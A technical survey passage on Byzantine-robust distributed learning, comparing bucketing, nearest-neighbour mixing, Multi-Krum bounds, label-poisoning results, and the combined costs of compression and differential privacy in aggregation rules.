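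Bucketing, the method of Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, uses each message only once. In every round, the server shuffles the messages, divides them into buckets of s and passes the average of each bucket to the robust rule. It resembles the median of group averages from 2017, except that the groups change each round. With s = 2, the 25 workers form 12 pairs with one left over, so 5 attackers can contaminate at most 5 of 13 buckets. With s = 3, there are 8 full buckets and one leftover worker, so the attackers can contaminate 5 of 9 buckets, a majority. If the shuffle is random, this happens in about 36% of rounds.

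Both methods reduce the spread from sampling noise and from differences between workers' data to roughly 1/s of its original size. They also raise the share of contaminated messages, as the groups of 2017 did. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, using pairs (s = 2) halves the spread but raises C² for the geometric median from 7.1 to 28.4, so the bound on its squared error roughly doubles. With a single attacker, C² rises only from 4.4 to 4.8, and the bound falls by almost half.

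The reduction in spread also depends on the random shuffle. If half of the honest workers send 7 and half send 13, a shuffle may put equal values together, and the variance stays at 9. Bucketing therefore improves the guarantee only on average over the shuffles, as in the definition by Karimireddy and colleagues. It doesn't lower κ, which has to hold for every outcome.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

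Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed in *Fixing by Mixing*, is deterministic. The server replaces each message with the average of its n − f nearest messages, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. Any two of these averages share at least n − 2f of their n − f messages. With n = 25 workers and f = 5 attackers, they share at least 15 of 20, so the mixed messages can't differ much.

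The earlier numbers show both the benefit and the cost. Four honest workers send 4, 8, 11 and 17, and an attacker sends 6. Each message is averaged with its three nearest neighbours:

| Message | Nearest four, including itself | Mixed message |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 6, 8, 11 | 7.25 |
| 8 | 4, 6, 8, 11 | 7.25 |
| 11 | 6, 8, 11, 17 | 10.5 |
| 17 | 6, 8, 11, 17 | 10.5 |
| 6 (malicious) | 4, 6, 8, 11 | 7.25 |

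Mixing reduces the variance of the four honest messages from 22.5 to 2.6, but it also moves their average from 10 to 8.9. With mixing, Krum returns 7.25 instead of the malicious 6. The median also returns 7.25, which is worse than the 8 it gave without mixing. If the attacker sends −1000 instead, that value is not among the nearest four for any honest worker, so all four honest messages become exactly 10 and both rules return 10.

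Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's κ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

Without attackers, mixing removes the errors that the medians and Krum make, because every mixed message is then the average of all messages. With attackers, it reduces κ to order f/n, which is the best possible order. As with bucketing, this holds whether the spread comes from sampling noise or from differences in the data. The server needs the value of f, and the amount of computation grows with n², as it does for Krum.

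The formula improves the proven upper limit on Krum's κ only if attackers are rare. With 25 workers, it lowers the limit from 6.3 to 2.4 if one is an attacker, but raises it from 8 to 18 if five are. A higher upper limit doesn't show that mixing does harm, but the theory gives no reason to use it with five attackers.

Experiments showed large gains outside the range where the formula helps. Allouah and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. Data differed greatly between workers, and the honest workers used momentum. The table gives the accuracy in per cent under the most damaging of five attacks. Without attackers, training reached 98% accuracy.

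| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Bucketing lowered the worst result of the geometric median, which fits the calculation above for a large share of attackers. Mixing wasn't best against every attack, though. The geometric median reached 92% accuracy alone and 81% after mixing against the attack of Baruch and colleagues. All figures are the highest accuracy during the run, so the final models may have been worse. The comparison also leaves out the plain average under attack.

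### Bounds for Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum averages the m messages with the best Krum scores. Practitioners often prefer it to Krum, but it had no robustness guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Any number above a valid κ is also a valid κ, so a published value may depend more on the proof than on the rule. To compare rules more precisely, they define κ* as the smallest valid κ for a given rule and seek upper and lower bounds on it.

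For m up to n − f, they prove

$$\kappa^*\;\le\;\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(\sqrt2+1)^2,\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac fm\right)^2\right\}$$

The first expression in the braces is about 5.8. It also covers Krum, where m is 1, and replaces the 6 in the earlier bound for that rule. The second expression falls as m grows, but with 5 attackers among 25 workers it is smaller than the first only when m is at least 13. Averaging only a few messages therefore gives no better guarantee than Krum. Each message's score here uses the n − f nearest messages, including the message itself, which is slightly more than in the original rule.

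Examples give lower bounds on κ*. Suppose 12 of 25 workers send 1 and 13 send 0, and five of the zeros are malicious. Krum returns 0, but the honest workers' average is 0.6. The squared error is 1.5 times the honest variance, so Krum's κ* is at least 1.5. The geometric median also returns 0, so the same bound applies to it.

Multi-Krum has a different weakness, which appears when five honest workers send −1, the other 15 honest workers send 0, and five attackers send a value just below 1. With m = 20, it discards the five messages at −1 because the malicious ones are slightly closer to the zeros. Its output is then about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25, so κ* is at least 1.33.

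The next table combines these results with the earlier bounds for the geometric median and the trimmed mean. Each entry is the range in which κ* must lie.

| Rule (n = 25) | 1 attacker | 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.04 to 0.27 | 0.33 to 2.67 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 0.17 to 1.79 | 1.33 to 4.43 |
| Geometric median | 1.00 to 4.36 | 1.50 to 7.11 |
| Krum | 1.00 to 6.08 | 1.50 to 7.77 |

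With one attacker, the trimmed mean is certainly more robust than Krum and the geometric median by this measure. The other rankings remain open because the ranges overlap. Multi-Krum has better bounds than Krum in both columns, but this doesn't prove it is the better rule.

The upper bound for Multi-Krum is also loose when attackers are rare. It approaches 1 as their share goes to zero, even though Multi-Krum with m = n − f and no attackers is the plain average, which has no error. The proof therefore doesn't show that Multi-Krum reaches the best possible order, f/n, without mixing. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact κ* of the medians and the trimmed mean open.

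### When the plain average does better

All of these guarantees assume that attackers can send anything. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study attackers who can only change the labels of their training data. Such attackers may mark spam as legitimate email, for example, but they compute their gradients and momentum exactly as instructed. Peng, Li and colleagues argue that robust rules can do more harm than the attack in this setting.

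In softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, the input data limit the length of a gradient whatever the labels are, so false labels can distort it only by a bounded amount. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's full gradient and the honest average, and ξ the largest such distance for an honest worker. If a share δ of workers is poisoned, the plain average moves by at most δA. Worker momentum again removes the error due to sampling noise, which leaves a squared error of order δ²A².

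A robust rule has an error that depends on ξ instead, because it may discard honest messages that lie far out. When workers hold very different data, A and ξ are of similar size, and Peng and colleagues obtain these orders:

| Rule | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|
| Plain average | δ²ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² |
| Centered clipping | δξ² |
| Lower bound for any rule | δ²ξ² |

The trimmed mean matches the plain average when few workers are poisoned, but its bound grows without limit as the poisoned fraction δ approaches one half. The comparison also omits a factor that appears in the proof for the trimmed mean and can be as large as the number of honest workers.

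The order δ²ξ² is consistent with the earlier lower bound of order δζ². That bound relies on an example in which a few workers' gradients lie much farther from the average than is typical, at a distance of about ζ/√δ if δ is small. The example can't occur if all honest workers are about equally far from the average and label changes can't push a gradient farther than that.

Peng and colleagues tested one poisoned worker among ten. It either changed each label b to 9 − b or chose the label that the current model considered least likely. The competing methods included the trimmed mean, centered clipping and LFighter, a defense that groups similar gradients and discards the small, dense groups. The results depended on how the data were distributed:

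- **Random split.** With softmax regression on MNIST, the plain average was clearly less accurate than the robust methods. With neural networks, most methods came close to training without an attack.
- **Moderate differences.** LFighter and FABA, another robust rule, did best in softmax regression. On CIFAR-10, the plain average did as well as these two.
- **One class per worker.** The plain average did best in all three tasks, while the trimmed mean failed with neural networks.

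The last setting is unusually hard for robust rules to handle. Each honest worker is the only source of its class, so a rule that discards a worker's gradient as an outlier removes that worker's class from training. The plain average keeps every class at a tenth of the total weight. The poisoned worker also holds all the images of one class, which helps explain why no method matched training without an attack.

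In a further test on MNIST, Peng and colleagues varied how much the workers' data differed and the share of false labels. When the data differed most, the plain average was best at every share of false labels from 0 to 100%. At the next level of difference, it was best up to 80%.

The plain average is justified only if the attack is limited. An operator who controls the software on every device may be able to rule out anything worse than false labels. If even one worker can send an arbitrary vector, A has no upper limit and the guarantee no longer holds.

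## Compression, privacy and the cost of less noise, 2021 to 2026

Besides the noise that comes from sampling and from differences between workers' data, many systems add more on purpose. Workers compress their messages because networks are slow, and they add random numbers to them so that the server can't reconstruct private data. Robust aggregation rules treat this noise like any other, so it also makes malicious updates harder to detect.

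### Noise from sending fewer numbers

A worker that trains the MNIST network has to send 79,510 numbers in each round. To save bandwidth, it can send a random 1% of them, and the server fills in zeros for the rest. The worker multiplies the entries it sends by 100, so the message is still correct on average. An entry of 0.2 arrives as 20 with probability 0.01 and as 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.01 × 20² − 0.2² = 3.96, which is 99 times 0.2². The same factor applies to every entry, so compressing a message m adds a variance of ω‖m‖², where ω is 99 if the worker sends 1% of the entries and 9 if it sends 10%.

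Compression raises the variance-norm ratio from r to 99 + 100r. Larger batches reduce r but cannot bring the ratio below 99, whereas Krum's limit for 25 workers with 5 attackers was 1/127.

The coordinate-wise median fails completely, even without an attacker. If 25 workers independently choose which entries to send, an entry of the median can differ from zero only if at least 13 of them send it, which practically never happens. The median is then zero in every entry, and training stops.

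Zhu and Ling (2021), in *BROADCAST*, worked out what compression does to the geometric median. If the server computes the median exactly, their argument bounds its expected squared error by

$$C^2\left(\sigma^2+\zeta^2+\omega G^2\right)$$

where G² limits the expected squared length of an honest stochastic gradient. With the plain average and no attackers, compression doesn't raise their bound on the final error, although at 1% the largest permitted step is about 100 times smaller. The difference arises because the average is correct in expectation, so the compression noise cancels over many small steps. The median turns part of the noise into a bias, which smaller steps don't remove.

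### Compressing only what has changed

BROADCAST reduces this noise by compressing differences. For each worker, the worker and the server keep identical copies of a vector h, which approximates the worker's recent gradients. A round has four steps:

1. The worker computes a gradient g with the SAGA correction.
2. It compresses the difference g − h and sends the result, Q(g − h).
3. The server reconstructs the message as h + Q(g − h) and takes the geometric median of all reconstructed messages.
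4. The worker and the server both add a·Q(g − h) to h, where a is a small constant.

When workers send 1% of the entries, the theory permits values of a up to 0.01. Setting a to 0.01 cancels the factor of 100, so step 4 copies the new entries of g into h. Each entry of h is then the value that the worker last sent, on average about 100 rounds ago.

The compression noise is now ω‖g − h‖² instead of ω‖g‖². If g has length 10 and h is 0.5 away from it, the noise falls from 9,900 to about 25. As training settles, each worker's gradient approaches a fixed vector. That vector isn't zero if the workers' data differ, but h approaches it too, so the compression noise disappears. This requires the SAGA correction, because without it sampling noise would keep changing g, and compression would multiply the variance of those changes.

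Zhu and Ling conclude that BROADCAST compresses gradients "for free", because its final error is of the same order as Byrd-SAGA's. Their theorem supports this only for very mild compression. The theorem requires ωC² to be at most μ²/(56L²), and μ can't exceed L. With 20 attackers among 70 workers, ω must therefore be below about 1/620, so every worker has to send at least 99.8% of its gradient entries.

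In the experiments, workers sent 10% of each vector, far outside the range of the theorem, and BROADCAST still performed well. Zhu and Ling trained logistic regression on COVTYPE and a smaller data set about mushrooms, using 50 honest workers, 20 Byzantine ones and the three attacks that Wu and colleagues had used against Byrd-SAGA. Directly compressed SGD and SAGA had large errors under sign-flipping and zero-gradient attacks. BROADCAST withstood all three attacks and did slightly better than Byrd-SAGA without compression. The attackers had to compress their messages too, because a full vector would have been easy to recognise, and Zhu and Ling attribute the small advantage to this. Compressing differences without the SAGA correction did worse, as expected.

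They also trained a small network on MNIST with 180 honest workers and 20 attackers. BROADCAST was more accurate than two other methods for compressed messages, one that sends only the signs of the gradients and another that discards the longest messages. The latter lost about 8 points of accuracy under a sign-flipping attack that was too weak to harm plain SGD. None of these tests included the attack of Baruch and colleagues.

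### Two running averages

BROADCAST inherits SAGA's table of stored gradients, which is too large for most neural networks. Byz-EF21-SGDM, published by Changxin Liu and colleagues in 2026, compresses changes in worker momentum instead. Li and colleagues extended it in Byz-DM21 by adding a second running average. In each round:

1. The worker computes a gradient g on a small batch and updates its first average, v ← βv + (1 − β)g.
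2. It averages the result again, u ← βu + (1 − β)v.
3. It compares u with h, the server's current copy of its message, and sends only the largest entries of u − h, for example the top 10%.
4. The worker and the server add these entries to h.
5. The server applies a κ-robust rule to the vectors h of all workers and takes a step.

The worker doesn't rescale the entries, so sending the top 10% loses at most 90% of the squared length of u − h, whereas random selection with rescaling adds an expected squared error of nine times that squared length. The top-10% message is no longer correct on average, but the omitted entries stay in the difference u − h, and the worker can send them later. This technique is called error feedback.

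Li and colleagues explain the benefit of the second average with a model that has one parameter. If every gradient has a noise of σ², the noise after one and two averages is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{(1-\beta)(1+\beta^2)}{(1+\beta)^3}$$

The second expression is (1 + β²)/(1 + β)² times the first, a ratio that approaches ½ as β approaches 1. It is smaller because the variance depends on the sum of the squared weights, and the second average reduces that sum by spreading the weight more evenly. With β = 0.9, the second average cuts the newest gradient's weight from 0.1 to 0.01, and its largest weight, 0.039, falls on gradients that are eight or nine rounds old.

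The lower noise comes at the price of a longer lag. A single average with a higher β achieves nearly the same:

| Averaging | Noise | Mean age of gradients | Weight of newest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, β = 0.9 | σ²/19 | 9 rounds | 0.1 |
| Twice, β = 0.9 | σ²/38 | 18 rounds | 0.01 |
| Once, β = 0.947 | σ²/37 | 18 rounds | 0.053 |

So for the same lag, the second average hardly reduces the noise. Its advantage, shown in the last column, is that a new gradient barely moves u, so u − h stays small and compression loses less. One compression term in the bound of Li and colleagues is therefore of order (1 − β)⁴, compared with (1 − β)² in the bound for Byz-EF21-SGDM, although another term of order (1 − β)³ remains.

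### What the convergence rates mean

Byz-DM21 takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds to find a model at which the gradient has length ε, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many rounds. Ordinary worker momentum converges at the same rate. Compression affects only terms that grow more slowly than ε⁻⁴, so sending fewer entries adds few rounds when ε is small.

Byz-VR-DM21 replaces the first average with the corrected average from momentum-based variance reduction. It needs on the order of ε⁻³ rounds, so halving ε multiplies the number of rounds by eight. Neither method needs full gradients or large batches.

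Both guarantees apply only down to the error caused by differences in the workers' data, which requires ε² to be at least 64κζ². The trimmed mean has a proven κ of 2.7 for 5 attackers among 25 workers, so the smallest gradient covered is about 13 times as long as ζ. In practice, we can therefore learn little from the proofs about the last stage of training when the workers' data are very different.

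### Tests of Byz-DM21

Li and colleagues measured the variance of honest messages during logistic regression on a9a, with 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine. The variance was lowest for Byz-VR-DM21 and stayed low after convergence. Byz-DM21, which never computes a full gradient, had about the same variance as Byz-VR-MARINA.

They then trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, again with 8 attackers among 20 workers, for 5,000 steps with batches of 64. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the geometric median. The table gives percentage accuracy without an attack and under the worst of four attacks. BR-DIANA is a version of BROADCAST without the SAGA correction.

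| Method | Even split: no attack | Even split: worst attack | Uneven split: no attack | Uneven split: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR-DIANA | 67.6 | 51.6 | 62.3 | 48.0 |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 71.1 | 42.9 | 64.2 | 26.8 |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | 80.9 | 64.1 | 72.6 | 20.2 |
| Byz-DM21 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 55.6 |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | 82.3 | 66.2 | 79.0 | 59.4 |

On evenly split data, the second average brought no clear benefit. Across three aggregation rules and five conditions, Byz-DM21 was less accurate than Byz-EF21-SGDM in 11 of 15 cases. Most gaps were within two points, but under label flipping Byz-DM21 was about six points lower. On unevenly split data, the second average greatly improved accuracy against the two attacks from 2019, which reduced Byz-EF21-SGDM's accuracy to between 20% and 27%.

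Both methods used β = 0.9, so Byz-DM21 also had twice the lag. The experiment can't show whether a single average with a longer memory would have withstood the same attacks. Byz-VR-DM21 did better than Byz-DM21 in nearly every case but computed two gradients per data point instead of one. The first two methods in the table sent random entries, while the other three sent the largest ones, so the type of compression may partly explain why the first two did worse.

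In a separate comparison on a9a with batches of 325 points, no variance-reduced method performed best against every attack. Byz-VR-DM21 did best against sign flipping and label flipping, while Byz-VR-MARINA did well against the attack of Xie and colleagues, and the method of Fedin and Gorbunov against that of Baruch and colleagues.

### Noise added for privacy

A server can sometimes reconstruct training data from the gradients it receives. Differential privacy limits this risk. It requires that changing one data point alter the probability of any set of messages by at most a factor of $e^ε$, plus a small allowance q. (This ε is not the target accuracy above.) Smaller ε and q mean stronger privacy.

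To achieve this, a worker first shortens each data point's gradient to a length of at most G. One data point can then change the average of a batch by at most 2G/b. The worker hides this change by adding independent Gaussian noise to each of the d parameters, with a standard deviation of

$$s=\frac{2G\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/q)}}{b\,\varepsilon}$$

The added variance is ds², so it grows with the size of the model, while the true gradient is never longer than G. With ε = 0.5, q = 10⁻⁶ and batches of 50, the noise alone makes the variance-norm ratio at least 12 for a model with 69 parameters and at least 14,000 for the MNIST network.

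Because s is proportional to 1/b, the variance falls with the square of the batch size. Even so, the noise conditions of the older rules require very large batches. With 25 workers, 5 of them attackers, and no sampling noise, the MNIST network would need batches of about 4,200 for minimum-diameter averaging, 27,000 for the coordinate-wise median and 67,000 for Krum, which is more than the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set.

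Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, derived this dependence on model size and concluded that combining the two protections is impractical for large models, because either the batch size has to grow in proportion to √d or the tolerable share of attackers has to shrink. In their example, ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, would need batches of more than 5,000 even before counting constant factors. The figure of 4,200 above uses their limit on the variance-norm ratio for minimum-diameter averaging, which is half the limit given earlier.

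They tested the conflict on a model with only 69 parameters that classifies websites as phishing or legitimate. Five of 11 workers carried out one of the two attacks from 2019, and the server used minimum-diameter averaging. With batches of 10, privacy noise alone hampered training. With batches of 50, training withstood either the noise or the attack alone, but the two together did noticeable damage. With batches of 500, it withstood both together. The conflict can therefore be resolved, but doing so requires larger batches.

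### From incompatible to expensive

In October 2021 the same group, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, published a less pessimistic analysis. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* first proves that no aggregation rule can satisfy the variance-norm condition everywhere if workers add any privacy noise. Privacy noise remains near an optimum, whereas sampling noise can vanish there if the model fits every data point exactly.

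They therefore require the condition only where the gradient is longer than some threshold, and prove that training reaches a point where it is no longer than that. The squared threshold must be at least of order

$$\frac{d\,\ln(1/q)}{b\,m\,\varepsilon}$$

where m is the number of data points. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, larger batches and a better choice of aggregation rule gave reasonable accuracy with both protections in place. These settings matter much less when an operator uses only one of the two.

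This paper also takes into account that the server doesn't know which data points a worker drew, which allows the worker to add less noise for the same privacy. If a worker draws 50 of 60,000 images, noise that would give ε = 0.5 for a known batch gives about 0.0005 per round. Privacy losses accumulate, so by simple addition the total ε over 1,000 rounds would be 500 if the batches were known and about 0.5 if they were not. A worker with fewer images benefits less.

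Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, trace the early pessimism to the noise condition, which is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. They measure the cost directly, with a privacy guarantee for the whole training run. If each worker holds m data points, the excess loss in the worst case is at least of order

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2}+\frac fn\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m^2}+\frac fn\,\zeta^2$$

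up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the price of privacy without attackers and the last is the familiar price of data difference. The middle term is the extra cost of having both protections, and it equals the first term times f/d. For the MNIST network with 5 attackers, it is about 16,000 times smaller than the first. The main obstacle for large models is thus privacy itself, and defending against attackers as well need not add much.

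Achieving this requires a rule suited to the noise. Privacy noise spreads evenly over all directions, so even the worst direction, the one with the most variance, has only a small part of the total, roughly a twentieth with 20 honest workers and a large model. Allouah and colleagues propose a rule that averages the n − f messages whose spread in their worst direction is smallest. Its error depends on the spread in that one direction. For the two medians, the upper bound on the middle term has an extra factor of d.

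Combined with worker momentum, the new rule matches the lower bound for strongly convex losses, up to a logarithmic factor. Like minimum-diameter averaging, however, it is slow because it has to search through subsets of workers. With 25 workers and 1,000 data points each, the lower-bound theorem covers only ε below about 0.013, which is very strong privacy.

All these results assume a server that follows the protocol but may spy on the workers. Allouah and colleagues, citing other work, note that privacy and robustness can even support each other if the operator trusts the server and only needs to prevent the finished model from revealing the data.

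### Batch size under a fixed budget

The advice to use larger batches ignores that computation is limited. If each worker can compute M gradients in total, batches of b leave only M/b steps. A simple bound shows the trade-off. Suppose all workers have the same data and the server uses the geometric median without momentum. With a step size of 1/L, the average squared gradient over the run is at most

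$$\frac{2L\,(F(x_0)-F^*)\,b}{M}+\frac{C^2\sigma^2}{b}$$

The first term grows with the batch size because training has fewer steps, and the second shrinks because each step is less noisy. The bound is lowest at

$$b=C\sigma\sqrt{\frac{M}{2L\,(F(x_0)-F^*)}}$$

C rises with the share of attackers, so the best batch size does too. The following table uses σ² = 1, 2L(F(x₀) − F*) = 100 and a budget of 10,000 gradients per worker.

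| Batch size | Steps | Bound, 20% attackers | Bound, 40% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 7.12 | 36.01 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.81 | 3.70 |
| 27 | 370 | 0.53 | 1.60 |
| 60 | 167 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.01 | 10.04 |

The best size is 27 with 20% attackers and 60 with 40%. The geometric median usually does better than its bound, so the best sizes in practice may be smaller.

Worker momentum largely removes this trade-off. Its guarantee depends on the noise per message divided by the number of rounds, (σ²/b)/(M/b) = σ²/M, which is the same for any batch size. An operator can therefore choose the batch size for other reasons, as long as enough rounds remain for the averages to build up. With privacy noise, larger batches help even when the total number of gradients stays the same, because the variance of that noise falls as 1/b² for a known batch and a fixed ε per round.

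### Costs of the remedies

The table compares the main ways to reduce sampling noise. J is the number of data points per worker, and a vector has one number per parameter. Bias means bias in an honest worker's message before the server aggregates it.

| Remedy | Gradients per round | Extra vectors per worker | Noise in the message | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of b points | b | none | σ²/b | none |
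| Stored gradients (SAGA) | 1 | J | shrinks as training settles | none |
| Worker momentum | 1 | 1 | σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β) | lags by β/(1 − β) rounds |
| Two running averages | 1 | 2 | about half that of momentum | lags by 2β/(1 − β) rounds |
| Corrected running average | 2 | 2, including the old parameters | as for momentum, plus a part that shrinks with the step size | no systematic lag |

Momentum reduces gradient noise with the least overhead for most neural networks. SAGA is still a good option for linear models trained on a finite data set. Using a larger batch is the only method that keeps information from earlier rounds out of the message, which matters if the attackers change.

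To compress differences, each worker must store one more vector, h, and the server must store a copy of each worker's h. The server's copies therefore offset some of the memory that a method saves by avoiding SAGA's table.

### Larger models

The models in these experiments are small. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters, and the variance measurements on a9a used a model with 123 features. For a language model with seven billion parameters, one vector with an entry for each parameter takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Each worker in Byz-DM21 stores three such vectors, or 84 gigabytes, and a server with 25 workers would need 700 gigabytes for its copies of h.

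Operators can avoid most of this by fine-tuning only a small part of the model. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged and, for each large matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 8, this reduces the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 256, from 16.8 million to 65,536. Messages and stored vectors shrink by the same factor. If the clipping length G stays the same, the total variance of the privacy noise does too, which would allow batches 16 times smaller. The variance-norm ratio may improve less, because the gradient for the thin matrices can also be shorter than that for the full matrix.

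One chapter of the thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* proves that Byz-VR-MARINA-PP is robust to attackers, and a separate chapter analyses low-rank adaptation and tests it on the language model RoBERTa. The thesis lists federated fine-tuning and more realistic Byzantine robustness as directions for future work.
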